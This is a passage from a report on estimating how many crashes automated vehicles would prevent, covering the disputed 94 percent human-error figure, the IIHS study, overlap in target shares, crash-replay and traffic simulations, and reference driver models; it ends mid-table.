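The investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail but inferred failures from visible external signs such as worn tyres, so the 2 percent of crashes attributed to vehicles is probably too low. According to Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, the survey also covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing. It therefore left out the early morning hours, when drunk and sleepy drivers presumably account for a larger share of crashes, and the minor collisions that make up most of police records.

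Germany has a nearly identical figure. Winkle reports that in the GIDAS accident database, human error accounts for 93.5 percent of accidents, road and weather conditions for 4.6 percent and technical failure for 0.7 percent. The similarity makes it unlikely that the American result is peculiar to one survey. But both figures describe what went wrong while people were driving, and the people who compiled them did not ask what a machine would have done.

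One crash from the American survey, which Mueller reproduces, shows how the coding works. A woman in a 1993 Toyota Camry was driving downhill around a curve in the rain, near the 40 mph limit. The car hit a quarter of an inch of standing water, spun across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread left. The investigators chose the tyres as the critical reason and listed driving too fast for the conditions and the wet road as associated factors. The crash therefore belongs to the 2 percent assigned to vehicles, although a driver who slowed down for the rain might well have avoided it. If the investigators had chosen her speed instead, the crash would have been part of the 94 percent.

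Any method that identifies the last failure before a crash will tend to select the driver, because every moving vehicle in the survey had a person at the controls. In the final seconds before a crash, that person is usually the only one who can still act. A badly designed junction has its effect much earlier in the sequence of events.

### From "a driver erred" to "automation would have prevented it"

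Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who works on automated driving, reported in Robohub's *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (2014) that several NHTSA officials had told him they deliberately avoided talking about causes. By 2020, however, the agency's page on automated vehicles stated that 94 percent of serious crashes "are due to human error". Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) gives other examples. Elaine Chao, then the transportation secretary, said much the same on television in 2018, and Ohio's transport department told readers that with automated vehicles "the factor of human error can then be omitted". A 2023 research paper, *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, goes further, stating that eliminating human error will cut crash deaths by as much as 94 percent. The survey behind the 94 percent figure did not measure a share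 of deaths.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport disasters, asked the government to stop using the 94 percent statistic. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she called its use dangerous because it relieves everyone other than drivers of responsibility for safety. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she complained that the automated-vehicle industry had used the figure to argue that "Our car will just fix it." NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days of her first remarks. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, still felt the need to tell Congress that the claim was incorrect when he testified on self-driving cars (Koopman, 2023).

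Homendy's main concern is that if everyone blames drivers, nobody will fix the roads. Streetsblog's 2020 article illustrates this with a driver who does 40 mph on a road posted at 30 but built for 40, turns a large pickup through a wide, badly lit corner and kills someone on the crossing. The critical reason would be the driver's failure to yield, but a tighter corner, better lighting or a lower bonnet might have saved the pedestrian despite this mistake. That is a good argument against spending only on driver education, but a weaker objection to automation, because a vehicle that reliably yielded would also have prevented this crash.

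Using 94 percent in a forecast is a problem because automation would have prevented a crash only if several things besides driver error were true. First, the automated system must not make the same mistake. That seems safe to assume for falling asleep, but much less so for decision errors, which accounted for nearly a third of all crashes in the survey and include driving too fast for the conditions and wrongly assuming what somebody else will do. An automated system can make both errors if its designers let it drive fast or if it predicts badly.

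The system also needs to be able to see what the driver missed. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, point out that some of the crashes assigned to drivers happen because a parked or queuing vehicle hides the danger from everybody. They work through the case of an automated car that wants to turn left across oncoming traffic while a line of vehicles waiting to turn the other way blocks its view. With ordinary lane widths, the driver of a hidden oncoming car first sees the turning car from 12 metres before the point where their paths cross. If that driver travels at speed v, takes a time r to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car stops in time only if

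v² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − v × r)

Even if the oncoming driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, which is very quick, the turn is guaranteed to be safe only if the oncoming car is travelling at no more than about 17 mph. At 25 mph that car covers almost 8 metres before its driver brakes and needs nearly 16 more to stop. Perfect sensors on the turning car would not help, since they can't see through a truck. The automated car can wait for a clear view, as a cautious person would, but then it holds up the traffic behind it. Shetty and colleagues use this to argue that vehicles should exchange data with each other and with the road. Their test is strict, because it requires a guarantee of safety and people make such turns every day without one. Still, a machine would have done no better than some of the drivers coded as having "turned with obstructed view", unless its designers had made it wait longer.

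The 94 percent figure is a share of crashes, and most crashes involve more than one driver. NHTSA's survey represents about 3.95 million drivers, of whom 2.05 million, or 52 percent, were assigned the critical reason for their crash. An automated car that replaced one of these 3.95 million drivers at random would therefore have replaced the driver with the critical reason only about half the time. In the other cases, it could have helped only by avoiding a collision that someone else was about to cause. An older NHTSA study found a similar split. A driver's behaviour had caused or contributed to 717 of 723 crashes, or 99 percent, but only 57 percent of the 1,284 drivers involved had contributed to their crashes. The figures above 90 percent thus best fit a country in which every vehicle is automated. A forecast for automated vehicles that make up a few percent of traffic should start from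 a much lower figure, then add the crashes they would prevent by responding to other drivers' mistakes.

A system designed to address a particular driver error often fails to prevent the crashes that error causes. Shetty and colleagues cite a study of 3.7 million General Motors vehicles in which driver aids reduced the crashes they were designed for by 3 to 81 percent. Some of those aids only warn the driver, so an automated driving system might do better, but the study is a reason not to assume it would prevent all of these crashes.

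Accident databases record the occasions when people failed, but not the far more numerous occasions when a driver noticed a child near the kerb and slowed down. Winkle writes that attentive drivers have substantial skill in defusing dangerous situations and that forecasters often underestimate human performance. Automated vehicles may also have difficulty in quite different situations from those that challenge people. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles crash or disengage are routine for people. Removing every human error from the accident record would not reveal those situations.

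The 94 percent figure is still informative despite these objections. Smith lists studies going back to 1979, by different teams in the United States and Britain, that each found human error in at least 90 percent of crashes. He considers the claim "a fine place to start" a discussion of automation, though not to end one. The Streetsblog article, though it strongly criticizes the statistic, accepts that human error plays a major role. If the critical reason is a driver's action in nearly every crash, then in nearly every crash somebody could have acted differently and perhaps avoided it. Very few crashes result from a broken axle or from ice that the driver could not have anticipated. The upper limit on what a much better driver could achieve is therefore high, and anyone who claims that automation could never prevent more than half of crashes has to explain why it would not be a much better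 driver.

This limit is rough, because the Camry crash is outside the 94 percent and a careful automated car might have avoided it. Also, even if a better driver could have avoided a crash, companies may not build an automated car that drives that well.

### A third of crashes, if automated cars drive like people

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US auto insurers fund, took up this question in 2020. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, returned to the 2005–2007 survey and looked at all the driver-related factors in each crash instead of only the last one. They sorted the factors into five categories. In the institute's press release, IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), these are:

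- Sensing and perceiving, which covers distraction, blocked visibility and recognizing a hazard too late.
- Predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed.
- Planning and deciding, which includes driving too fast or too slowly for the road, driving aggressively and following too closely.
- Execution and performance, meaning the wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection and other failures of control.
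- Incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then assumed that every vehicle on the road was automated, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. They counted a crash as avoided if sensing and perceiving errors were its only driver-related factors or if a driver was incapacitated. The first group made up 23 percent of crashes and the second 10 percent. The other 67 percent could still happen. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) divides these into 61 percent with poor decisions, wrong predictions or similar errors, 4 percent with unknown factors and 2 percent with vehicle failures.

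Some accounts give 24 percent for perception alone and a total of 34 percent, because the paper exists in two versions. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Says Autonomous Vehicles Have Crashes Too* (2020) reprints the abstract of the first, dated May 2020, which gives 24 percent for perception alone and 39 percent for crashes with planning and deciding factors. The version published in the *Journal of Safety Research* that December gives 23 and 41 percent. The change is consistent with the researchers finding planning errors in some crashes they had first attributed to perception alone, but the abstracts do not explain it. The later figures, 23 percent and a total of 33, are the ones to use, though the correction matters little for a forecast. In the narrow-reach example in the first table of this report, lowering the target share from 34 to 33 percent reduces the crashes averted from 50,400 to 48,800.

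The word "only" matters much more, because it excludes crashes in which a perception error came together with some other mistake. This is largely why Mueller and colleagues arrive at 33 percent, while in Singh's table, from the same survey, recognition errors and falling asleep together account for about 45 percent of all crashes. If a speeding driver looks down at a phone and runs into a stopped car, the critical reason might be the phone, but speeding is a planning factor, so the crash would be among the 67 percent that remain in their estimate. An automated car that drove just as fast but never looked away might have braked in time, so excluding such crashes makes the estimate too low even on its own terms. Other assumptions make it too high, since no real sensors work perfectly and some drunk drivers' crashes would also have happened to a sober person driving at the same speed. They couldn't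 say which of these errors is larger without replaying the crashes.

The result also depends on a condition. IIHS opened its press release by saying that automated vehicles might prevent only about a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". Mueller and colleagues asked what seeing better and always being sober would achieve if the cars otherwise took the same risks as people. They did not predict that the cars would take those risks. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* soon omitted the condition, reporting that IIHS had concluded that robocars "will prevent about 34% of accidents".

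Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, disputed the study the same day. Axios reports that it compared the study to saying that "a marble won't roll very far if it's not round", since companies program their cars to obey speed limits and traffic laws. *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (Bellon, 2020) reports that the coalition put the avoidable share at 72 percent but called any such estimate "fundamentally speculative". According to Fudzilla, the 72 percent includes crashes that involved speeding or breaking traffic laws. The first version of the study gives 23 percent of crashes with speeding and 15 percent with illegal manoeuvres. Adding these to the study's 34 percent gives 72, so this is very likely how the coalition got its number.

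The coalition reasonably argues that automated cars could be made never to exceed the speed limit, and a forecast that leaves this out is hard to defend as a best guess. But IIHS also reasonably argues that passengers in a hurry may dislike a car that keeps to the limit while others overtake it, or slows to a crawl near a school, and companies have to sell rides to them. Obeying the limit is also not always enough in the rain, as the Camry's crash at about the legal speed shows. Whether automated cars will drive more cautiously than their passengers would like depends on decisions by companies and regulators, which a crash database from 2005 cannot predict.

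Speeding and illegal manoeuvres are also easier to remove than prediction and execution factors, which a company can't remove simply by programming the car to follow the rules. In the journal version, 17 percent of crashes have prediction factors and 23 percent have execution factors. IIHS gives the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system at first struggled to identify her. Once it had, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then failed to carry out the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

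The next table repeats the wide-reach example from the beginning of the report, changing only the target share to show how much it matters. The 50 percent figure is an estimate, which Shetty and colleagues take from earlier work, of the share of crashes due to overt errors such as impaired driving and breaking traffic rules.

| What the automated vehicles are assumed to fix | Target share | Crashes averted |
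|---|---|---|
| Any driver error that was the critical reason | 94 percent | 146,400 |
| Perception, incapacitation, speeding and illegal manoeuvres | 72 percent | 111,200 |
| Overt errors only | 50 percent | 76,000 |
| Perception and incapacitation, with human driving habits otherwise | 33 percent | 48,800 |

The estimate in the top row is three times the one in the bottom row, yet the top, second and bottom rows all use the same set of about 5,470 crashes. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the vehicles will behave, and better records of human drivers' crashes would do little to settle it. IIHS itself has since found that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68 percent less often per mile than people do in four cities, which suggests that at least one company's cars differ from human drivers in more than how well they see.

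### Why target shares cannot be added

The coalition's sum also counts some crashes more than once, a smaller flaw that is common in forecasts of this kind. It adds the share of crashes with speeding to the share with illegal manoeuvres, but a driver can speed through a red light. In Mueller's slides, the shares for speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely and other aggressive driving are 23, 15, 3 and 3 percent, which add up to 44. But only 41 percent of crashes have any planning or deciding factor. About 3 points of the sum are therefore double-counted, and the true figure behind the 72 percent could be as low as 69. The broader categories overlap far more. Planning, execution and prediction factors add up to 81 percent of crashes, although only 61 percent have at least one of them.

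Overlap is a serious problem when researchers estimate target crashes separately for each vehicle function. Winkle and his colleagues did this in simTD, the German project on connected cars, where each of the 13 warning functions targeted between 0.2 and 24.9 percent of injury accidents. They weighted their sample of 13,821 injury accidents to match official statistics, so these shares can be applied to the 335,845 injury accidents in Germany in 2007. The function with the widest reach then had about 84,000 target accidents a year, and the narrowest about 700.

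Two of the functions were cross-traffic assist and a warning for stop signs. Imagine a driver who misses a stop sign and gets hit by a car on the main road. Either warning might have helped, so the accident belongs to the target crashes of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 accidents cross-traffic assist could influence 25 and the stop-sign warning 10, and that 8 are the same accidents. The two together could influence

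25 + 10 − 8 = 27

accidents, and not 35. The stop-sign warning adds only 2 accidents to what cross-traffic assist already covers, even though on its own it covers 10.

The 13 functions form 78 pairs that could overlap, and three or more functions could influence the same accident. From the published range alone, we can conclude only that the combined share is at least 24.9 percent, the share for the function with the most target accidents. The combined share would be exactly 24.9 percent if that function's target accidents included those of the other 12. Finding the actual share requires checking each accident and counting it once if any function could influence it.

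The same thing happens with effectiveness. Suppose each of the two warnings prevents half of its target accidents. Adding their separate benefits gives 12.5 + 5 = 17.5 accidents prevented out of 100. If the warnings succeed and fail independently, they prevent three quarters of the 8 shared accidents, and the total is 15.5. If they fail in the same accidents, because a driver who ignores one warning also ignores the other, the total is 13.5.

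Forecasters also risk double counting when they estimate an automated driving system's target crashes by adding up categories of crashes. For example, a freeway crash in which a tired driver follows too closely could be counted under freeway automation, fatigue and rear-end collisions. Winkle notes that such overlaps exist between studies as well as within them.

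## Estimating avoided crashes by simulation

Forecasters cannot observe effectiveness (e in the formula) before an automated vehicle is on the road, but they can estimate it by rerunning crashes in a simulation with the automated system driving, rather than setting it to 1. This replaces one large guess with many smaller assumptions about sensors, reaction times, brakes and other drivers, some of which researchers can check individually.

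### Replaying a crash with a different driver

In a counterfactual simulation, researchers reconstruct a real crash and replay it with a different driver to see whether it would still happen. For part of the German GIDAS database, investigators use evidence from the scene to work out how each road user moved during roughly the last five seconds before the impact. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, points out that these paths depend on assumptions, since nobody recorded the vehicles moving. GIDAS also covers only crashes in which somebody was hurt. According to FAT, the German car industry's research association, the format for the reconstructions excludes trucks of more than 7.5 tonnes. Researchers who want to test forecasts for heavy freight trucks, such as Aurora's, therefore need other data or the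 extended format that FAT has set out to develop.

Next, the researchers replace the driver with a model of the automated system. They find the moment when the driver began to brake or swerve, delete the driver's movements from then on, and let the model control the car. The other vehicle keeps to its original path. Often there is little evasive action to delete. When Winkle and a colleague reviewed police reports from Saxony on accidents in bad weather or poor visibility, they found no record of evasive action in 95 percent of cases.

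When the system takes over in the simulation can bias the result. Five seconds is long enough to test emergency braking, but an automated system drives the whole trip and may avoid the conflict much earlier. Olleja gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which would have slowed the car well before the reconstruction begins. If the simulation activates it only in the last five seconds, it faces a situation it would never have reached, so it looks less effective than it is. The other vehicle's fixed path causes an error that can be in either direction, because a real driver might respond when the automated car brakes early.

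The computer then runs the scene forward and records whether the vehicles collide and at what speed. Some crashes still happen, but more slowly. To count that benefit, researchers use an injury-risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of a certain severity at each collision speed. If f(s) is the number of crashes at speed s and r(s) is the risk of serious injury at that speed, then

expected serious injuries = sum over all speeds s of f(s) × r(s)

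Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 crashes happen at 40 km/h, where the risk of serious injury is 30 percent. The system avoids 60 of them and slows the other 40 to 20 km/h, where the risk is 8 percent. Serious injuries fall from 30 to about 3. The system prevents 60 percent of the crashes but 89 percent of the serious injuries, so a forecaster has to know which percentage e refers to.

Finally, the researchers weight their sample to match a country or a continent. In *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019) grouped German and European casualties by age, location and light, then divided the European number in each group by the German number to get the group's weight. Each cyclist aged 55 or under who died in the German sample represents 522 deaths in the European data, and each cyclist over 55 who died outside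 a town represents 948. With weights this large, an error in reconstructing a single fatal crash can noticeably change the European total.

The International Organization for Standardization sets out a common method for such assessments in ISO 21934. Assessors state the question they want to answer, describe the baseline (the traffic situations without the system), run the same situations with the system, choose the measures for comparing the two, and show that their models and data are good enough for the purpose. Part 1 of the standard is a technical report, so it describes good practice and does not set a pass mark. Assessors can build the baseline by replaying real events as they happened, varying them to get more cases, or generating new cases from statistics on many events.

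### The driver's reaction in the simTD project

The simTD project used this method for its estimates of cross-traffic assist. Its final evaluation report, *TP5-Abschlussbericht* (2013), puts the function's target share at 8.9 percent of injury accidents. All the functions together could influence up to 34 percent, a figure that cannot be calculated from the 13 separate shares. The researchers took 450 of the target accidents for cross-traffic assist from GIDAS and reran them with and without the warning.

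The warning does not brake the car, so its effect depends on how the driver reacts. The estimated share of target accidents avoided ranged from 9.9 to 73.3 percent across the assumed driver reactions, which the researchers based on driving-simulator experiments.

A simple example shows how such small differences can have a large effect. It uses the project's three reaction times, and the other numbers are invented. A car is travelling at 50 km/h when the driver gets a warning 25 metres before the point where another car will cross. Full braking slows the car at 8 metres per second squared and half braking at 4.

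| Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Full braking | Half braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 seconds | 7.5 metres | Stops 5 metres short | Reaches the crossing point at 26 km/h |
| 0.72 seconds | 10 metres | Stops 3 metres short | Reaches it at 31 km/h |
| 1.06 seconds | 14.7 metres | Reaches it at 19 km/h | Reaches it at 38 km/h |

Half a second of extra reaction time adds about 7 metres to the stopping distance, enough to turn a safe stop into a collision. How hard the driver brakes matters even more here, since no driver who brakes at half strength stops in time. The share of drivers who brake hard is therefore a major assumption.

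The range is 3,000 to 22,000 injury accidents avoided per year if every car had the system, given a target share of 8.9 percent and Germany's accident numbers for 2007. Winkle concludes that such a wide range shows only a tendency. Yet simTD's summary of the benefits gives a single figure for cross-traffic assist, estimating that it could avoid 66 percent of the target accidents that cause at least moderate injuries. The summary also estimates that the project's functions could save up to €6.5 billion a year in accident costs if every vehicle had them. Neither figure shows how much the estimates depended on the simulated driver.

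The researchers tested the radio link on the road with two cars approaching an urban junction at 50 km/h. At 97 metres from the junction, each car had a better than 99 percent chance of receiving the other's message. That left seven seconds, and the cars needed only about 30 metres to stop. Designers can't use all of that time, because most drivers will give way without any help, and people would soon ignore a system that warned about every one of them.

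When a car brakes automatically, the simulation doesn't need to include the driver's reaction time. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) describes a newer simulation of GIDAS crashes in which a radio message triggers automatic partial braking before the car's own sensors trigger emergency braking. The main uncertainties are technical, such as whether the message arrives and when the sensors can see past an obstruction. Engineers can measure these on a test track more easily than they can predict how a surprised driver will react.

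The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Revealed That Crash Frequency was Reduced* (2025) summarizes a German simulation in which emergency braking reduced crashes between cars and cyclists at urban intersections by up to 88 percent in one scenario and 94 percent in another. These are maximums for particular scenarios, so using either as the average e for intersections would probably overestimate the benefit.

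### Combining simulation with track tests

Physical tests of a prototype can show whether a simulation accurately represents what the system can do, but they are expensive, so few are run. Kovaceva and colleagues developed a way to combine these tests with simulation for cars that automatically brake or steer to avoid pedestrians and cyclists. They applied it to prototypes from PROSPECT, a European Union research project.

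The study reran 1,943 GIDAS crashes in simulation, sorted into twelve situations. The simplest version of the system avoided 85 percent of the crashes in which a car turning left hit an oncoming cyclist, but only 22 percent of those in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. On the test track, robots drove the prototypes towards dummies in 44 runs, and the cars avoided the dummy every time.

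The researchers combined the results by adding the track tests to the simulation's counts of avoided and unavoided crashes. In one situation at 15 km/h, the simulated system avoided 20 crashes and failed to avoid 11. The single track test at that speed was a success, and the researchers gave it double weight. This made the count 22 to 11 and raised the estimated chance of avoiding the crash from 65 to 67 percent. The method is an example of Bayesian updating, in which new evidence shifts an earlier estimate by an amount that depends on how much earlier and new evidence there is.

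With this weighting, the estimated reduction across the situations studied was 78 percent for deaths (interval 70 to 85 percent) and 60 percent for serious injuries (interval 47 to 71 percent). Raising the weight of the track tests from zero to ten times that of a simulated crash increased the estimate for deaths only from 78 to 79 percent and the estimate for serious injuries from 58 to 63 percent. Using a different statistical method for the injury-risk curve changed the estimated reduction in deaths to 83 percent.

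The estimate looks stable, but the track tests could hardly have lowered it. Kovaceva and colleagues note that dummies are expensive and easily damaged, so projects have a reason to run only the tests they expect to pass. The tests did not include a pedestrian behind an obstruction, the case in which the simulated system did worst. The tests may also have been easier than the crashes. When a car turning right would have hit a cyclist going the same way, the system avoided 37 percent of the crashes in simulation but avoided a crash in all six track runs. If each run had a 37 percent chance of success, the probability of six successes in a row would be about 1 in 400. The cars on the track travelled at 10 or 15 km/h, which may explain part of the difference.

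A better check would be to test the system on a track in situations chosen at random from the simulated crashes, including those it is expected to fail. A forecaster could then compare its failure rates on the track and in simulation.

Kovaceva and colleagues next assumed that 20 percent of cars would have the system and that 82 percent of drivers would leave it switched on. If so, the system would prevent between 264 and 317 deaths a year in the European Union. The effectiveness in this estimate comes from the simulation, but the adoption figure is only an example, based on how quickly airbags spread.

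### Waymo's replay of fatal crashes

Waymo has tested a complete automated driving system this way. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked up every fatal crash between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area served by the company's driverless taxis. They could reconstruct 72 crashes in which a passenger vehicle was among the first to collide and for which they had a map. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 cases.

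In 52 cases, the software replaced the driver who had started the crash with an unexpected move, and it avoided the crash every time. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's move. Scanlon and colleagues report that it prevented 82 percent of these crashes and lowered the risk of serious injury in another 10 percent. In the remaining three cases (8 percent), another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind, and the outcome was much the same as in the real crash.

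The perfect score for the drivers who started crashes was largely to be expected, because software that obeys traffic rules and never gets drunk or tired was unlikely to repeat many of the original mistakes. The 82 percent is more informative, because automated cars will have to deal with other people's mistakes for as long as people drive. But it is based on only 39 cases, and sampling error alone would give a range of about 67 to 91 percent. The perfect score is based on 52 cases, so it is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

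The software avoided 84 of the 91 crashes, or 92 percent. This figure can't serve as e for the whole United States. Scanlon and colleagues chose a local sample to match the streets where the cars would drive, and they found that the mix of fatal crashes in Chandler differed from the mix elsewhere, with a larger share between vehicles crossing or turning across each other's paths than in the rest of the Phoenix area. They also warn that police reports leave some details of the reconstructions uncertain and that they ran each case only once. Some results might have been different if a pedestrian had stepped out half a second later or the software had noticed a car slightly late. Running each crash many times with small changes would show how often the result changes.

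Like any sample of human crashes, this one leaves out situations that are difficult only for automated vehicles. The study therefore provides evidence about e but none about n, the added crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues also see a risk of tuning the software to fit such a small sample. The usual protection is to test on held-out data, meaning crashes that the developers have never used to design or adjust the system. Such data is hard to preserve because Waymo considers every collision it learns about for its collection of test scenarios. This is a sensible way to improve the cars, but a future replay of the Chandler crashes would no longer be a fresh test. Researchers could instead use crashes from a later year or a new city, preferably chosen by an outside body.

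Waymo also used simulation to estimate how many collisions its test operators had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, most of them with a trained operator who could take over. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulating what would have happened if the operators had not intervened added 29 more. So 62 percent of the events in Waymo's early safety record were simulated, and their number depended on how the simulated road users reacted. Leaving them out would have been worse, because the software would have been credited with avoiding collisions that the operators prevented. The record Waymo has since accumulated on rider-only trips, which have no operator, does not need this correction.

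### Choosing a human to compare with

The Chandler replays compared the software with drivers who had been in fatal crashes. Outperforming those drivers is much easier than outperforming an alert one. Regulators and companies also want to know whether a good driver would have avoided the crash, so they use a reference driver model, a set of equations that describes how a competent human would react.

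Regulators often ask that the reference driver be careful and competent. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats care as noticing a risk in time, and competence as handling a critical situation well. The two can conflict, because a very careful driver brakes for every possible danger, which keeps people safe but holds up traffic.

UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, includes two such models as guidance on which crashes a system should avoid. Olleja and colleagues tested them on cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in front.

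One of the models, here called the threshold model, reacts only once the other car has clearly left its lane position and the time to collision is under two seconds. (Time to collision is the time left until two vehicles meet if neither changes speed or direction.) The model then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the danger and 0.75 seconds for starting to brake. At 100 km/h the car covers 32 metres in those 1.15 seconds. The fuzzy safety model projects both cars' paths forward and begins to brake gently as soon as the projected paths overlap, even if the overlap is some way off.

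Olleja and colleagues took 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. They replaced the driver's braking in each case with braking simulated by the models. The threshold model reacted half a second later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three of the cases. The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it reacted 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers on average, and sometimes earlier than a human plausibly would.

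If regulators used the threshold model as the standard, a car could pass while reacting more slowly than ordinary volunteers. Using the fuzzy model could lead them to reject a car that drives better than people do. The choice of model could also change an effectiveness estimate. If a forecaster assumes that attentive people would have avoided half of the target crashes, automation's estimated advantage over them will be smaller than its estimated advantage over the drivers who crashed.

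The test covered only 38 events, and some of the video was poor. All the events were near-crashes, in which the driver avoided the collision, so a model could equal the human drivers' score but never beat it. A test that included real crashes could show whether the fuzzy model's early braking saves people whom a human driver would have hit. Olleja argues that researchers should validate reference models on everything from everyday driving to severe crashes before regulators rely on them.

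Waymo has its own reference model, which represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. *Collision Avoidance Testing* describes how the company uses the model as a standard that its software must meet in simulated emergencies. Waymo has also run the model through Chandler crashes, excluding those in which the car is hit from behind. In these simulations the model starts from the situation Waymo's software had reached, so the comparison shows how well each reacts in an emergency, but not how well each avoids getting into one.

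### Simulating traffic and counting near-misses

Replays start from a crash, whereas traffic simulation creates a stream of virtual vehicles, some automated and some driven by models of people, and lets them interact. Researchers can vary the share of automated vehicles and see how this affects the others. *Potenzieller gesellschaftlicher Nutzen durch zunehmende Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, by Rösener, Sauerbier and colleagues, scales traffic simulation results up to the whole of Germany and suggests that automating half of motorway driving would avoid about 30 percent of motorway injury crashes. If only the automated vehicles benefited, they would need to have 60 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

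Researchers identify the near-misses in these simulations with surrogate measures, most commonly time to collision. A car that is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers choose a threshold, perhaps 1.5 seconds, and count how often the time to collision falls below it. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

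A surrogate measure such as near-misses helps forecast crashes only if the two fall together. If automation halves the number of close approaches, crashes may fall by much more or much less than half. Automated cars that react quickly might even follow each other closely without danger, so near-misses would rise while crashes fell. Researchers can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare events, to extrapolate from the closest approaches they have observed to collisions, but this assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events.

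Olleja and colleagues found reason to doubt this. They took 211 near-crashes from SHRP2 and ordinary driving from drone recordings of German highways, and removed the following driver's braking so that the car ran into the one in front. They then compared these artificial crashes with real rear-end crashes from GIDAS and simulated emergency braking in both sets. The braking system avoided a larger share of the artificial crashes than of the real ones.

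The real crashes were more severe than the simulated ones, and in more than half of them the vehicle in front was not slowing down when it was hit. The method could not generate such crashes because Olleja and colleagues started from cases in which the car in front had braked. Part of the gap in severity probably arises because GIDAS excludes crashes without injuries. But an estimate of e based on mild events is likely to be too high for serious crashes.

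Estimates can also be wrong if the simulated human drivers behave unrealistically. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test of one published model on 3,279 human lane changes on a highway. The researchers fitted the model to each lane change and then put it in the same situation. It crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. The model could fail even when the human's manoeuvre was not dangerous. In a simulation, an automated car surrounded by such drivers would face dangers that don't exist on real roads.

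To validate a traffic simulation, researchers can first run it with human drivers only and compare the results with the crashes police recorded on the same roads. The simulation should match the recorded crashes in number, type and severity, ideally for a period the researchers did not use to set it up. Olleja found no study of this type that had checked severity in terms of injury risk or the change in speed at impact. Even a prominent 2021 simulation by Feng and colleagues was validated only on how often crashes happened.

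### Making rare crashes frequent

Since severe crashes are so rare, a plain traffic simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated event receives a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulation

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a dangerously short gap, and that the automated car crashes in 20 percent of those cut-ins and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in 50,000 cut-ins. A plain simulation of a million cut-ins would produce about 20 crashes, and the estimated crash rate would have a standard error of about 22 percent.

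Now the researcher makes half of the simulated cut-ins dangerous and runs only 1,000. About 500 have a short gap, and about 100 end in a crash. Each of these crashes gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is

100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002

The estimate is again one in 50,000, with an uncertainty of less than 10 percent. It is better than the earlier estimate and took a thousandth of the computing.

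The correction is accurate only if the probabilities used in it are accurate. If short gaps occur once in 5,000 cut-ins, twice as often as assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more runs would not reveal the mistake. Researchers can check the frequency against traffic recordings that they did not use to build the simulation. They can also run a long plain simulation once to see whether it gives the same crash rate, though this would not detect a wrong frequency if both simulations share it.

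The method can also miss dangers that nobody thought of. In the example, an ordinary cut-in has a weight of about 2. If the car crashed in just one of the 500 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because a sensor misread the other vehicle, that crash would add 0.002 to the estimated rate, making it about a hundred times higher. But if such failures happen in one of every 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, the 500 runs would probably contain none, and the estimate would be several times too low. Henry Liu says automated vehicles mostly get into trouble in situations that are routine for people. If so, a researcher who picks the dangerous half of the simulation from records of human crashes would concentrate the computing on the wrong situations.

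## Crashes that automation adds or cannot avoid

Forecasters can estimate e by replaying human crashes, but they cannot estimate n, the crashes that happen only because a vehicle is automated, this way. Four things can put an automated vehicle in a crash, and they affect different parts of the formula.

| Origin of the crash | Example | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user's mistake that the vehicle cannot escape | A truck runs into a car waiting at a red light | Lowers a |
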